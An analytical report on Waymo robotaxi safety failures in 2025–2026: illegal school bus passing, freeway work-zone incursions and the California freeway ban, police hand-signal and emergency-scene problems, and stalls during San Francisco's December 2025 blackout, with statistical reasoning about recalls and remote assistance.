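The Atlanta incident prompted Austin school district staff to review footage from the district's bus cameras, which film vehicles passing an extended stop arm. They found 19 violations by Waymo vehicles between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo, an assistant police chief said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*.

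Austin ISD set out its complaint to Waymo on 20 November in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one recording, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. This temporary limit on the operational design domain, like the one Waymo later adopted for floods, would have taken the cars off the road for about eight hours a day, including both rush hours. Waymo refused, according to a district spokesperson cited in CBS News's *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

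The letter also argued that Waymo's software updates were not working, because five of the violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that the updates were in place. But Waymo only began installing the update that day and finished on 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo's assurance was premature, but these five violations do not show that the update failed.

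### Why the cars set off again

On 24 November 2025, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 cars, five days later.

According to the filing, which NHTSA published, the behaviour came from a conflict between two rules. One required the car to stay stopped for a school bus with active signals, and the other required it not to obstruct priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. Both rules had existed for some time without causing this problem, but a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new method, the system sometimes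 classified a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

Waymo did not publish the forecasts. The software may have predicted that the bus was about to pull out, although an extended stop arm is good evidence that a bus will stay stopped. Either way, the car had detected the bus and begun to respond correctly. The fault lay in prediction and in letting the rule about obstruction override the rule about stopping.

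Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers traced the cause in October. With the update, released outside Waymo's normal schedule, the car no longer treats avoiding obstruction as more important than waiting for the bus. The update also contains "other enhancements" for school buses, which the filing does not describe.

This defect does not seem to explain every violation. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then. Waymo did not install the faulty release widely until mid-September, a month after Austin's school year began. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 to January 2026, a period that began three months before the release existed.

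The filing also noted that a car passing a bus could still detect people and avoid them. That reduces the danger, but sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind the bus. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. No school bus appears to have been involved. Waymo said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. Even on Waymo's account, immediate detection did not prevent the collision. The law requires drivers to stop for a stopped school bus so that a child's safety does not depend on anyone's reaction time.

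### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The violations continued after the update. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a bus whose red lights had been flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, so a late signal cannot explain that violation.

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Its latest published findings, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), are preliminary. They describe an incident in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January, in daylight and clear, dry weather.

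A school bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, a 35 mph road with no median. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way.

1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
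4. Another car passed the bus, this time in the eastbound lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

The Waymo was right to stop while it was in doubt. The agent's answer removed the doubt without making the situation any safer.

The car's ability to reject such advice is weakest as a safeguard in cases like this, because the car requests help when its own software cannot settle a question and so has little basis for overruling the reply. It can check a suggestion to drive into a wall against its sensors. Here, it either had no independent check on whether the signals were active, or the check was not strong enough to outweigh the one-word reply from Michigan.

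The NTSB has not said why the agent answered "No". Flashing lights can be hard to make out in a still image or a jerky video. The agent may also have noticed other cars driving past the bus, as they normally would if its signals were off. Both are guesses, and neither explains well why the agent missed two extended stop arms in daylight.

A wrong "No" from the agent is also much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes", because the car may drive towards a child crossing the road. A wrong "Yes" only makes the car wait until the bus leaves or someone corrects the error. A safer design could therefore require more evidence for "No", such as agreement from a second agent, or keep the car stopped for as long as its sensors detect anything resembling a stop arm.

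The December recall would not have prevented this incident. It dealt with cars that set off because they were supposedly obstructing a bus, whereas this one set off after a person told it that the signals were inactive. NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might matter. On 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo how the car or its remote staff decide that the car may pass a stopped bus.

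Waymo's cars may also have had trouble recognizing the buses' signals. Waymo met the Austin district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions", according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven buses from different manufacturers. The official who supplied the buses said "another two or three violations" followed the test.

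The NTSB later added an incident from 25 March to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would appear in 2027 or early 2028.

### Whether the update worked

The simplest test is to compare weekly violations before and after the update. Austin had 19 violations up to 14 November, or about 1.5 a week. By late January the district had counted 23, so there were four more in the nine and a half weeks after Waymo finished the update. That is 0.6 a week, excluding about three weeks of school holidays.

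The number is small, but the fall is probably real. At the old rate, there would have been about ten violations in those six and a half weeks of school, and chance alone would bring the count down to four or fewer only about 3 per cent of the time. The update seems to have fixed a good part of the problem in Austin, but some violations still occurred.

NHTSA's figures look worse for Waymo. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. On 6 November 2026, it replaced its investigation with a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 cars, and NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

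Most of the incidents could have come after the update even if it helped a great deal. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the 13 weeks before the update and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60 per cent would have come afterwards, although the weekly rate would have fallen from about 1.5 to 0.6. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so its cars would have met more buses each week.

Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA marked its total incident count as confidential and listed only eight citations from Austin. Most of Austin's known violations came before the update, so NHTSA must be counting a different set of incidents.

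Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging if true, because the period includes roughly 20 weeks of school. But a citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first case in Waymo's recall filing never led to a citation.

A proper rate would divide the violations by the number of times a Waymo encountered a school bus with its signals on. NHTSA asked for a similar figure in December 2025, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo has said publicly only that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country. If "thousands" means 2,000 to 9,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week would be one in every 1,300 to 6,000 encounters. That range is too favourable because it leaves out violations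 in every other city, and Waymo may be counting buses that its cars could legally pass.

### How often human drivers do it

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that did so were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo maintains that its safety around school buses is "superior to human drivers".

The usual national figure for illegal passings of stopped school buses comes from the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services. Bus drivers in the participating states count illegal passings on a single school day, and the association scales the count up to a full year, which gives tens of millions. Converting this total to a rate would require knowing how many drivers met a stopped bus and waited. The count also depends on what busy bus drivers notice, and Austin's bus drivers had not reported any Waymos.

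Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, put human violations around Austin's school buses at more than 10,000 a year before the district reduced them. Over 36 weeks of school, that is about 280 a week, compared with 1.5 for Waymo before the update. On those numbers, Waymo's cars did better than human drivers only if they made up more than about one in 185 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. The drop in human violations since then raises the share Waymo would need.

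Nobody has published that share. Waymo could supply much of the missing data, because a robotaxi that stops for a school bus also records which nearby drivers stop.

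## Closed lanes, police and emergency scenes, 2025 to 2026

School buses all carry much the same signals, but road crews and police officers improvise more. They use cones, flares, parked vehicles or a raised hand to override lane markings, traffic lights and the car's stored map. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several had driven into closed lanes and one had tried to overtake police cars that were holding back traffic.

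### What a car has to infer

Cones are easier to recognise than to interpret. If a crew closes a freeway lane 3.6 metres wide with 16 cones set 15 metres apart, the row slants across the lane over 225 metres, and each cone stands only 24 centimetres further across than the last. Wind from a passing truck could shift one cone by half a metre, and the line from that cone to the next would then point the wrong way. The software therefore has to fit a line through many cones, and a car travelling at 65 mph (29 metres a second) passes the whole row in under eight seconds.

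A row of cones closes a lane only because drivers agree to treat it as a barrier. Each gap between cones is about three times the length of a car, so software that only looks for objects to avoid would find plenty of room to drive through.

A row of cones also doesn't show which side of it is open. Drivers work that out from signs, arrow boards and the traffic ahead. If a car ends up on the wrong side, the lane ahead is empty and has a line of cones along its edge, so it looks much like a lane the crew has left open. Some cones don't mark anything, such as a stack on the back of a truck.

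The software first has to determine whether a person who gestures has the authority to direct traffic. It must distinguish a police officer, who can send cars through a red light, from a pedestrian waving to a friend. Clothing is only a partial guide, because a road worker and a cyclist may wear the same reflective vest. An officer may also hold back one stream of traffic while waving another through, so the software has to work out which gesture is meant for its own car. An order to stop remains in force until someone cancels it, even if the officer is briefly out of sight.

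Hogan adds two awkward cases in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. In one, someone who is not a police officer waves the car through a red light. In the other, a police detour leads onto a highway where the robotaxi is not allowed to drive.

In a traffic break, police use their driving to order traffic to stay behind them. According to Hogan, one or more California Highway Patrol cars enter the freeway with their lights on and zigzag slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap ahead where crews can remove debris or clear a crash.

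At any moment, though, a single patrol car occupies only one or two lanes. If it takes six seconds to drift from the left-hand lane of four to the right-hand one, a car 30 metres behind and travelling 15 mph faster would get past in about the same time. Software that plans only a few seconds ahead could therefore keep finding a free lane. To interpret the manoeuvre correctly, the software has to connect the flashing lights with a movement that repeats over a much longer period than an ordinary lane change.

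### Into the work zones, spring 2026

Waymo opened driverless freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, then added Miami in May 2026 and Austin in September 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Its cars had been driving on Phoenix freeways without a safety driver since 2024, at first with employees as passengers, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

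The first closed-lane incidents in Waymo's June recall filing, published by NHTSA, happened in Phoenix in April 2026. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs and into planned freeway work zones. Waymo's field safety committee started reviewing the incidents on 20 April, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place, including better awareness of closures.

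On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. The company stopped freeway rides in all four areas where it then offered them.

In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride he and his fiancée took that month from San Mateo to San Francisco. He said the car began "freaking out" near a merge where one lane had disappeared and there were "cars all over the place". It sped up through the work zone despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and police chased it. It eventually left the highway for a residential neighbourhood. CBS News does not give the day, so it is unclear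 whether Slade's car was one of the seven.

His account makes sense geometrically. In an ordinary lane change, a car 2 metres wide might move sideways at 1 metre a second. At 65 mph, it would travel almost 60 metres while crossing the line of cones, and with cones 15 metres apart it would hit several. At 15 mph, moving sideways a little faster, it needs only about 9 metres and can fit through a single gap. A car is therefore most likely to get between cones in slow traffic, such as the queue at a merge. Once through, it has no other vehicles in its lane to slow it down.

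### Whether the software put other hazards first

Waymo filed the recall on 17 June and amended it on 2 July. NHTSA published both versions, which describe the defect in the same words. A car might enter a freeway work zone and drive through it at speed because its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the work zone.

Failing to recognise a work zone is a fault in perception, while recognising one and driving in to avoid another hazard is a fault in planning. In its chronology, Waymo attributes the six Phoenix incidents to cars that "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, so the explanation about priorities does not apply to them. For the seven Bay Area cars, Waymo gave both explanations, joined by "and/or". It did not say how many cars made each mistake or which hazards they were avoiding, and it left the space for the cause of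 the defect blank.

Planning software could make the second mistake by choosing the path with the lowest total penalty. Suppose a robotaxi is in a queue where trucks are merging. The software estimates a 2 per cent chance of contact if it stays in its lane and 0.1 per cent if it moves into the empty lane behind the cones. If crossing the cones adds only a small penalty, the software chooses the closed lane. The calculation leaves out workers who may be standing 300 metres further on, beyond the distance over which the software forecasts movement.

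If the penalty for crossing cones were so high that the software never did it, the car could not swerve between them to escape a truck that was about to crush it. Swerving is the right decision in that case, and a careful human driver would do it too, but would then brake and look for a way out. Waymo's word "inappropriately" suggests that the company wants to keep some version of the escape manoeuvre and use it less often.

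The remedy covers both explanations. Waymo told NHTSA that the new software recognises freeway work zones better, ranks them more appropriately against other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be inside one. The ranking fix is reasonable evidence that Waymo found a ranking fault in at least some of the incidents. It is weaker evidence of how many, since a cautious company would also fix a fault it only suspected.

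Slowing down is the most useful of the three changes if the others fail, because it doesn't require certainty. With moderate braking, a car needs about 105 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 16 from 25 mph. Slowing down also leaves time for remote assistance, which Waymo said it had expanded for cars that enter a freeway work zone. A car at 65 mph covers 290 metres in the ten seconds that a staff member might need to look at the scene and answer.

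The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and had it in every car capable of driverless operation by 29 June. It told Engadget that it had identified "an area of improvement", had restricted freeway driving voluntarily and had notified regulators itself. The filing supports the claim that Waymo acted quickly in May. However, Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in April, which did not prevent the larger group of incidents four weeks later.

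### Closed lanes again in the autumn

Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its amended filing. The return was probably gradual, since Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported it on 29 July. The closed-lane incidents then resumed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) gives a total of 11 since 1 October. Eight happened up to 6 November and three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, the car site AutoSpies' summary of Waymo's later recall filing.

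| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned work zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | Apparently includes US 101 near Burlingame | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
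| 9 November | No city reported | 3 | Entered freeway lanes closed off with cones |

The best-documented of the autumn incidents happened on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, Waymo changed its cars' approved operating limits to make them less likely to enter closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones, according to Shepardson's *ウェイモのリコール、通行止め車線への進入11件が理由*, which cites the filing. Waymo's restrictions on flood-prone roads had failed in a similar way in Atlanta that May.

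It is hard to tell how much the June software helped. The first recall lists 13 incidents over 38 days in spring, and the second lists 11 over 40 days in autumn, when Waymo had more cars and more freeway routes. These counts suggest little improvement, but the spring total is too low because the June filing also mentions "other events" that it does not describe, and the two filings may count incidents differently. Waymo would have to supply the number of closures its cars passed correctly to make the effect clearer.

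If the autumn total includes the three cars near Burlingame, 18 of the 24 incidents in the table happened on four days. Repeat incidents also occurred in 2023, when two robotaxis hit the same towed pickup. This clustering makes part of the problem easier to solve. If each day's incidents happened at a single closure, Waymo could have prevented up to 14 of the 18 by barring all its cars from that stretch of road as soon as the first one drove in. But it would have needed to notice the first incident within minutes, and a car that has not recognised a closure would not report it.

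Companies can plan for scheduled closures even earlier, because road authorities know about them in advance. Waymo's June remedy included operational changes to identify planned work zones better. A company can use a schedule to route cars away from a ramp before they come near it, but crews may start late, finish early or close a different lane from the one planned. Schedules also don't include closures that police set up after a crash. Infobae notes that when a road changes suddenly, a car's detailed map may not match what its sensors detect.

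### The traffic break on I-280

On 6 November, the day after the Burlingame incident, a Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). AutoSpies adds that the car briefly used the shoulder.

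The car must have detected the patrol cars, because it steered around them without hitting one. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the software identified them as police vehicles. Even if it did, the usual rules for emergency vehicles are of limited help. Drivers should pull over for one that approaches from behind and slow down or move over for one at the roadside. In a traffic break, the police car is ahead and moving more slowly than the traffic it is controlling. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles that kept changing lanes, which a car can normally overtake.

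Google's old rule of slowing down when in doubt would have been enough here. A patrol car that crosses four lanes, turns back and crosses them again should prove one forecast after another wrong, as the woman chasing the duck did in 2014. Needless braking is risky on a freeway, but a traffic break slows everyone behind the patrol car anyway, and following it at a distance would have been safe even if the software could not determine why it was weaving.

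Hogan did not know what a traffic break was when he moved to California. He says his first one confused him, but he naturally stayed behind the police, and he argues from this that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules. That fairly describes how he coped, but a car could get the same result from a simple rule against overtaking a police car that has its lights on and is moving across the lanes. His argument is stronger for the next improvised signal, which that rule would not cover. He expects developers to deal with such situations one at a time, as they come up.

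Hogan thinks that the Waymo would probably have avoided hitting anything and that the real danger is a car driving on a road that workers or police believe they have closed. People clearing debris rely on the traffic break to keep vehicles away, so they have no reason to watch for cars and may be standing in a live lane or have their backs to the road.

### California's order

On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit, barring the company from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It announced the decision on 17 November. The department determined that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active work zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. Its spokesperson also referred to the incidents of 18 May, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous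 vehicles from state freeways*.

The order was much narrower than the DMV's 2023 order against Cruise, which suspended both of the company's driverless permits. Waymo could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where it said it was giving more than half a million rides a week. In effect, the regulator removed freeways from the cars' operational design domain. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that this could change the routes, length and cost of trips.

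Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order did not cover. It said it wanted to evaluate its performance and would continue freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* counts this as Waymo's second freeway pause since it began offering freeway rides in 2025. Waymo's June filing shows that the company also restricted freeway driving in April, but does not give the extent of the restriction.

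Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Its statement about the order did not mention the traffic break. The company also cites its low rate of injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that rate covers all its driving, so it is little help in judging what happens when a car enters a work zone.

Twenty-four incursions without a collision are too few to rule out a one-in-50 chance that an incursion ends with a car hitting a worker. At that rate, 24 incursions would pass without a casualty about 62 per cent of the time. Infobae reports that road workers' associations and transport unions also object that crews normally rely on eye contact with a driver to avoid being hit, which is impossible with a driverless car.

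The dates also make it hard to call the incidents "isolated". The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over the May incidents. This is the strongest argument for the DMV's order. A second series of incursions after a recall is harder to attribute to bad luck than a single one, and it is evidence that Waymo had not understood the problem as well as it thought.

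The restriction will stay until Waymo shows that it has corrected the deficiencies. The department wants evidence that driverless cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, but it has given no timetable and published no pass mark. Waymo would need about 3,000 closures in a row without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a car fails at fewer than one in 1,000. If 30 cars with the same software handled the same row of cones correctly, that would not count as 30 separate tests. Simulation and tests with safety drivers can add variety if Waymo includes closures that look different from those where its cars have already failed.

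### Two more recalls, and an officer out of sight

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that 4,488 cars were recalled, the company's whole driverless fleet. One recall concerns cars driving into closed freeway lanes. When NHTSA published that filing on 24 November, Waymo was still working on the remedy and keeping its cars off freeways. Waymo described both recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology as it expands to more complex driving, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*.

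The other recall concerns intersections where police officers or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies describes in most detail:

1. An officer signalled to the robotaxi to stop, and it stopped.
2. Crossing traffic briefly blocked its view of the officer.
3. The intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward.
4. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

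The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car had followed the officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view.

The car had recognised the officer and interpreted the gesture correctly, which is the hard part of the task. It then seems to have treated the order as lasting only while the officer was visible. Software designed around traffic lights is poorly prepared for this, because a red light stays lit for as long as cars must stop, while an officer may raise a hand for two seconds and then turn to face another street.

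When an officer is directing traffic, a car has to keep track of whether the officer is still there and whether the order still applies. Tracking can preserve the officer's position for a few seconds behind a passing truck. For the order, the car needs a rule about what ends it, such as a wave from the same officer or the officer's departure. If the rule is too strict, the car will stay stopped after the officer has walked away and the traffic lights apply again. It could then ask remote assistance, since it is already stopped and waiting a few more seconds does no harm.

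The officer's view was also more useful than the car's in this crash, because an obstruction hid the other vehicle from the car. An officer in the middle of an intersection can often see along streets that a waiting driver can't, so the fact that an intersection looks empty is a poor reason to overrule the officer's signal.

AutoSpies reports that Waymo started installing the update in mid-September, four months after the crash. The Straits Times reports that Waymo finished on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on I-280. The recall covers hand signals at intersections, so even a car with the update might not have recognized an order that police gave by weaving across a freeway.

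### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, four months before California's order, the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the whole industry describing a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking the paths of ambulances and firefighters, and failing to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones.

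Morrison called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 that places the fault in the design rather than in a broken part. He also rejected the defence that these scenes are too unusual to plan for, writing that they "are not rare or extreme edge cases" (quoted in Stumpf, *'Public Trust Is Earned'*). That is plainly right for a large fleet, because fire engines and ambulances are out every day in every city where robotaxis operate, even though any one driver may rarely come across a house fire.

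In the letter, NHTSA asked companies to prioritize the problem and announced meetings where they would present solutions. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) and a Reuters report in Claims Journal both give the end of July as the deadline. Stumpf gives the end of the year, which is probably a mistake. The letter set no specific penalties, according to Popa, but NHTSA warned that it would continue to use its enforcement powers against developers that did not act. The letter did not identify incidents or name its recipients, so outsiders cannot easily check the pattern or see which companies had improved.

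Waymo did not immediately respond to questions about the letter from Reuters, whose report includes no reply from any other company. Six days before the letter, Waymo had told NHTSA that its June software improved how its cars respond to authorised emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. The improvement is narrow because most fires, arrests and medical emergencies happen outside work zones.

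Local media reported one such case in late May, when a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked a route that fire trucks were using to reach a burning apartment building. A car that stops because it cannot interpret a scene may stop where a fire truck needs to go. To get out of the way, it has to estimate how wide the truck is and where it will turn, and then find somewhere to move. Firefighters may also need the space to stay clear after the first truck has passed, as more trucks arrive and crews lay hoses across the road.

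A Waymo drove through the middle of a police standoff, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. The article mentions reports from around the same time that Waymo had made its software drive more assertively, and suggests that this may have led to rasher behaviour, but it offers no evidence that the change affected the car at the standoff. The explanation may be simpler. Police cars parked at the roadside may leave a lane open, and officers crouching behind them are out of the Waymo's path. The software could have detected every person and vehicle correctly, predicted that none would move into the lane, and classified the lane as safe to drive through.

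Flares and smoke are also difficult for the sensors. A flare on the road is small and reflects few laser pulses, so the car relies mainly on its cameras to detect the light. Smoke scatters laser pulses, but software that ignores the returns from exhaust fumes could also discard those from a fire's smoke. Radar can detect a vehicle behind the smoke but cannot show that something is burning.

Waymo's vision-language model, which the company says can respond to a burning vehicle, could in principle also recognise a standoff or a fire scene. But the model is slow, and the car also needs to know where the closed area ends. If firefighters have not put out cones, the only signs of the boundary may be the position of their trucks and the direction other drivers turn to avoid the scene.

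## Dark traffic lights, crowds and rail crossings, where stopping can cause harm

Google's rule of stopping when in doubt worked well in 2014, when one car waited on a quiet street for a woman who was chasing a duck. It works much less well when hundreds of cars stop at the same time, or when a car stops on a railway line.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's robotaxis got stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

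### Asking before crossing

Drivers in California must treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars do the same, but that a car may first ask remote assistance to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services in the state, that the car then stays where it is until someone answers.

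Cars ask a remote worker to confirm that a signal is dark because it can look dark when the power is off or when low sun has washed out the lamp in the camera image. If the software mistakes a working red light for a dead one, the car will stop, wait its turn and then drive through the red light into traffic that has a green. A remote worker can usually rule out this mistake in seconds. Waymo says it introduced the check "out of an abundance of caution" early in its service, and that the check had worked in smaller outages.

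The approach also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Some signals were dark by noon, but Waymo reported no notable trouble until about 5 pm, when requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections for them. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

The company has not explained why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed. The sun set around that time, so unlit signals may have become harder to see, but heavier traffic or a wider outage could also explain the surge.

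### How many cars stalled

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of the cars were in the area without power at some point, and they stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help.

The second number is a count of stops, not cars, and averages almost two per car. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, apparently confusing the two. Waymo adds that some of the stops were caused by traffic or other people's driving, not by dark signals. Nobody has published how many cars stalled at dark signals or for how long. Each stop in the count lasted at least two minutes, so together they total at least 53 hours.

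In more than 96 per cent of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the rest manually. SFCTA counted at least 63 of these, though Waymo says some were parked out of the way.

### A queue with invented numbers

A small example shows how the same number of staff can be plenty one hour and far too few the next. None of its numbers come from Waymo.

Suppose ten people answer requests from the cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send five requests a minute, at random moments, and fewer than one in 1,000 arrives when all ten people are busy.

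Then the power fails, and within five minutes 300 cars reach dark signals and send requests to the staff. The staff answer 100 requests in that time, so 200 cars are still waiting. The last car to send a request will wait ten minutes.

The next signal is dark too, so each car soon needs another answer. With 300 cars sharing 20 answers a minute, each car gets one every 15 minutes. If it can drive for two minutes after each answer, it then stands still for 13. This cycle repeats until the power returns.

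| Staff | How often a car asks | Time standing still per request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | At every dark signal | 13 minutes |
| 20 | At every dark signal | 5.5 minutes |
| 10 | At one dark signal in ten | About half a minute |

Ten staff members can keep up with about 50 cars that request help at every signal. Above that number, each extra car adds three seconds to every other car's wait. Doubling the staff shortens the waits, but having the cars request help less often shortens them far more.

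The real jam was probably worse than a simple queue, because a waiting car also blocks whatever is behind it. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff would then need to free the car at the front first, even if another car's request came in earlier, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as a separate case.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, so outsiders can't work out how large an event the system could handle.

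### The telephone queue

People trying to get the cars moved also had to wait. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie finally called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road.

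The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor. The December blackout was larger, but by then Waymo had been warned that its hotline could be hard to reach in an emergency.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a city bus or tram, delaying one by 41 minutes. Another Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. SFMTA believes these numbers are too low because staff had more urgent things to do than fill in reports. It also concedes that the harm done by the cars is hard to separate from the harm done by the power cut.

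Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended service. Turning away new riders doesn't help cars already waiting for an answer. Cars returning to the depot may also have had to cross more dark intersections.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's staff now get an alert when cars' requests for help with dead signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole area as having no power so that cars there have less need to ask. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that in a regionwide outage the cars do not need to contact remote assistance at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

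Arithmetic supports Waymo's approach, even though it sounds less cautious. Suppose the software wrongly judges one lit signal in 1,000 to be dark, and that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 really is dark. About half of its "dark" judgements are then wrong, so asking makes sense. In an area where 90 per cent of signals have no power, only about one in 9,000 of those judgements is wrong.

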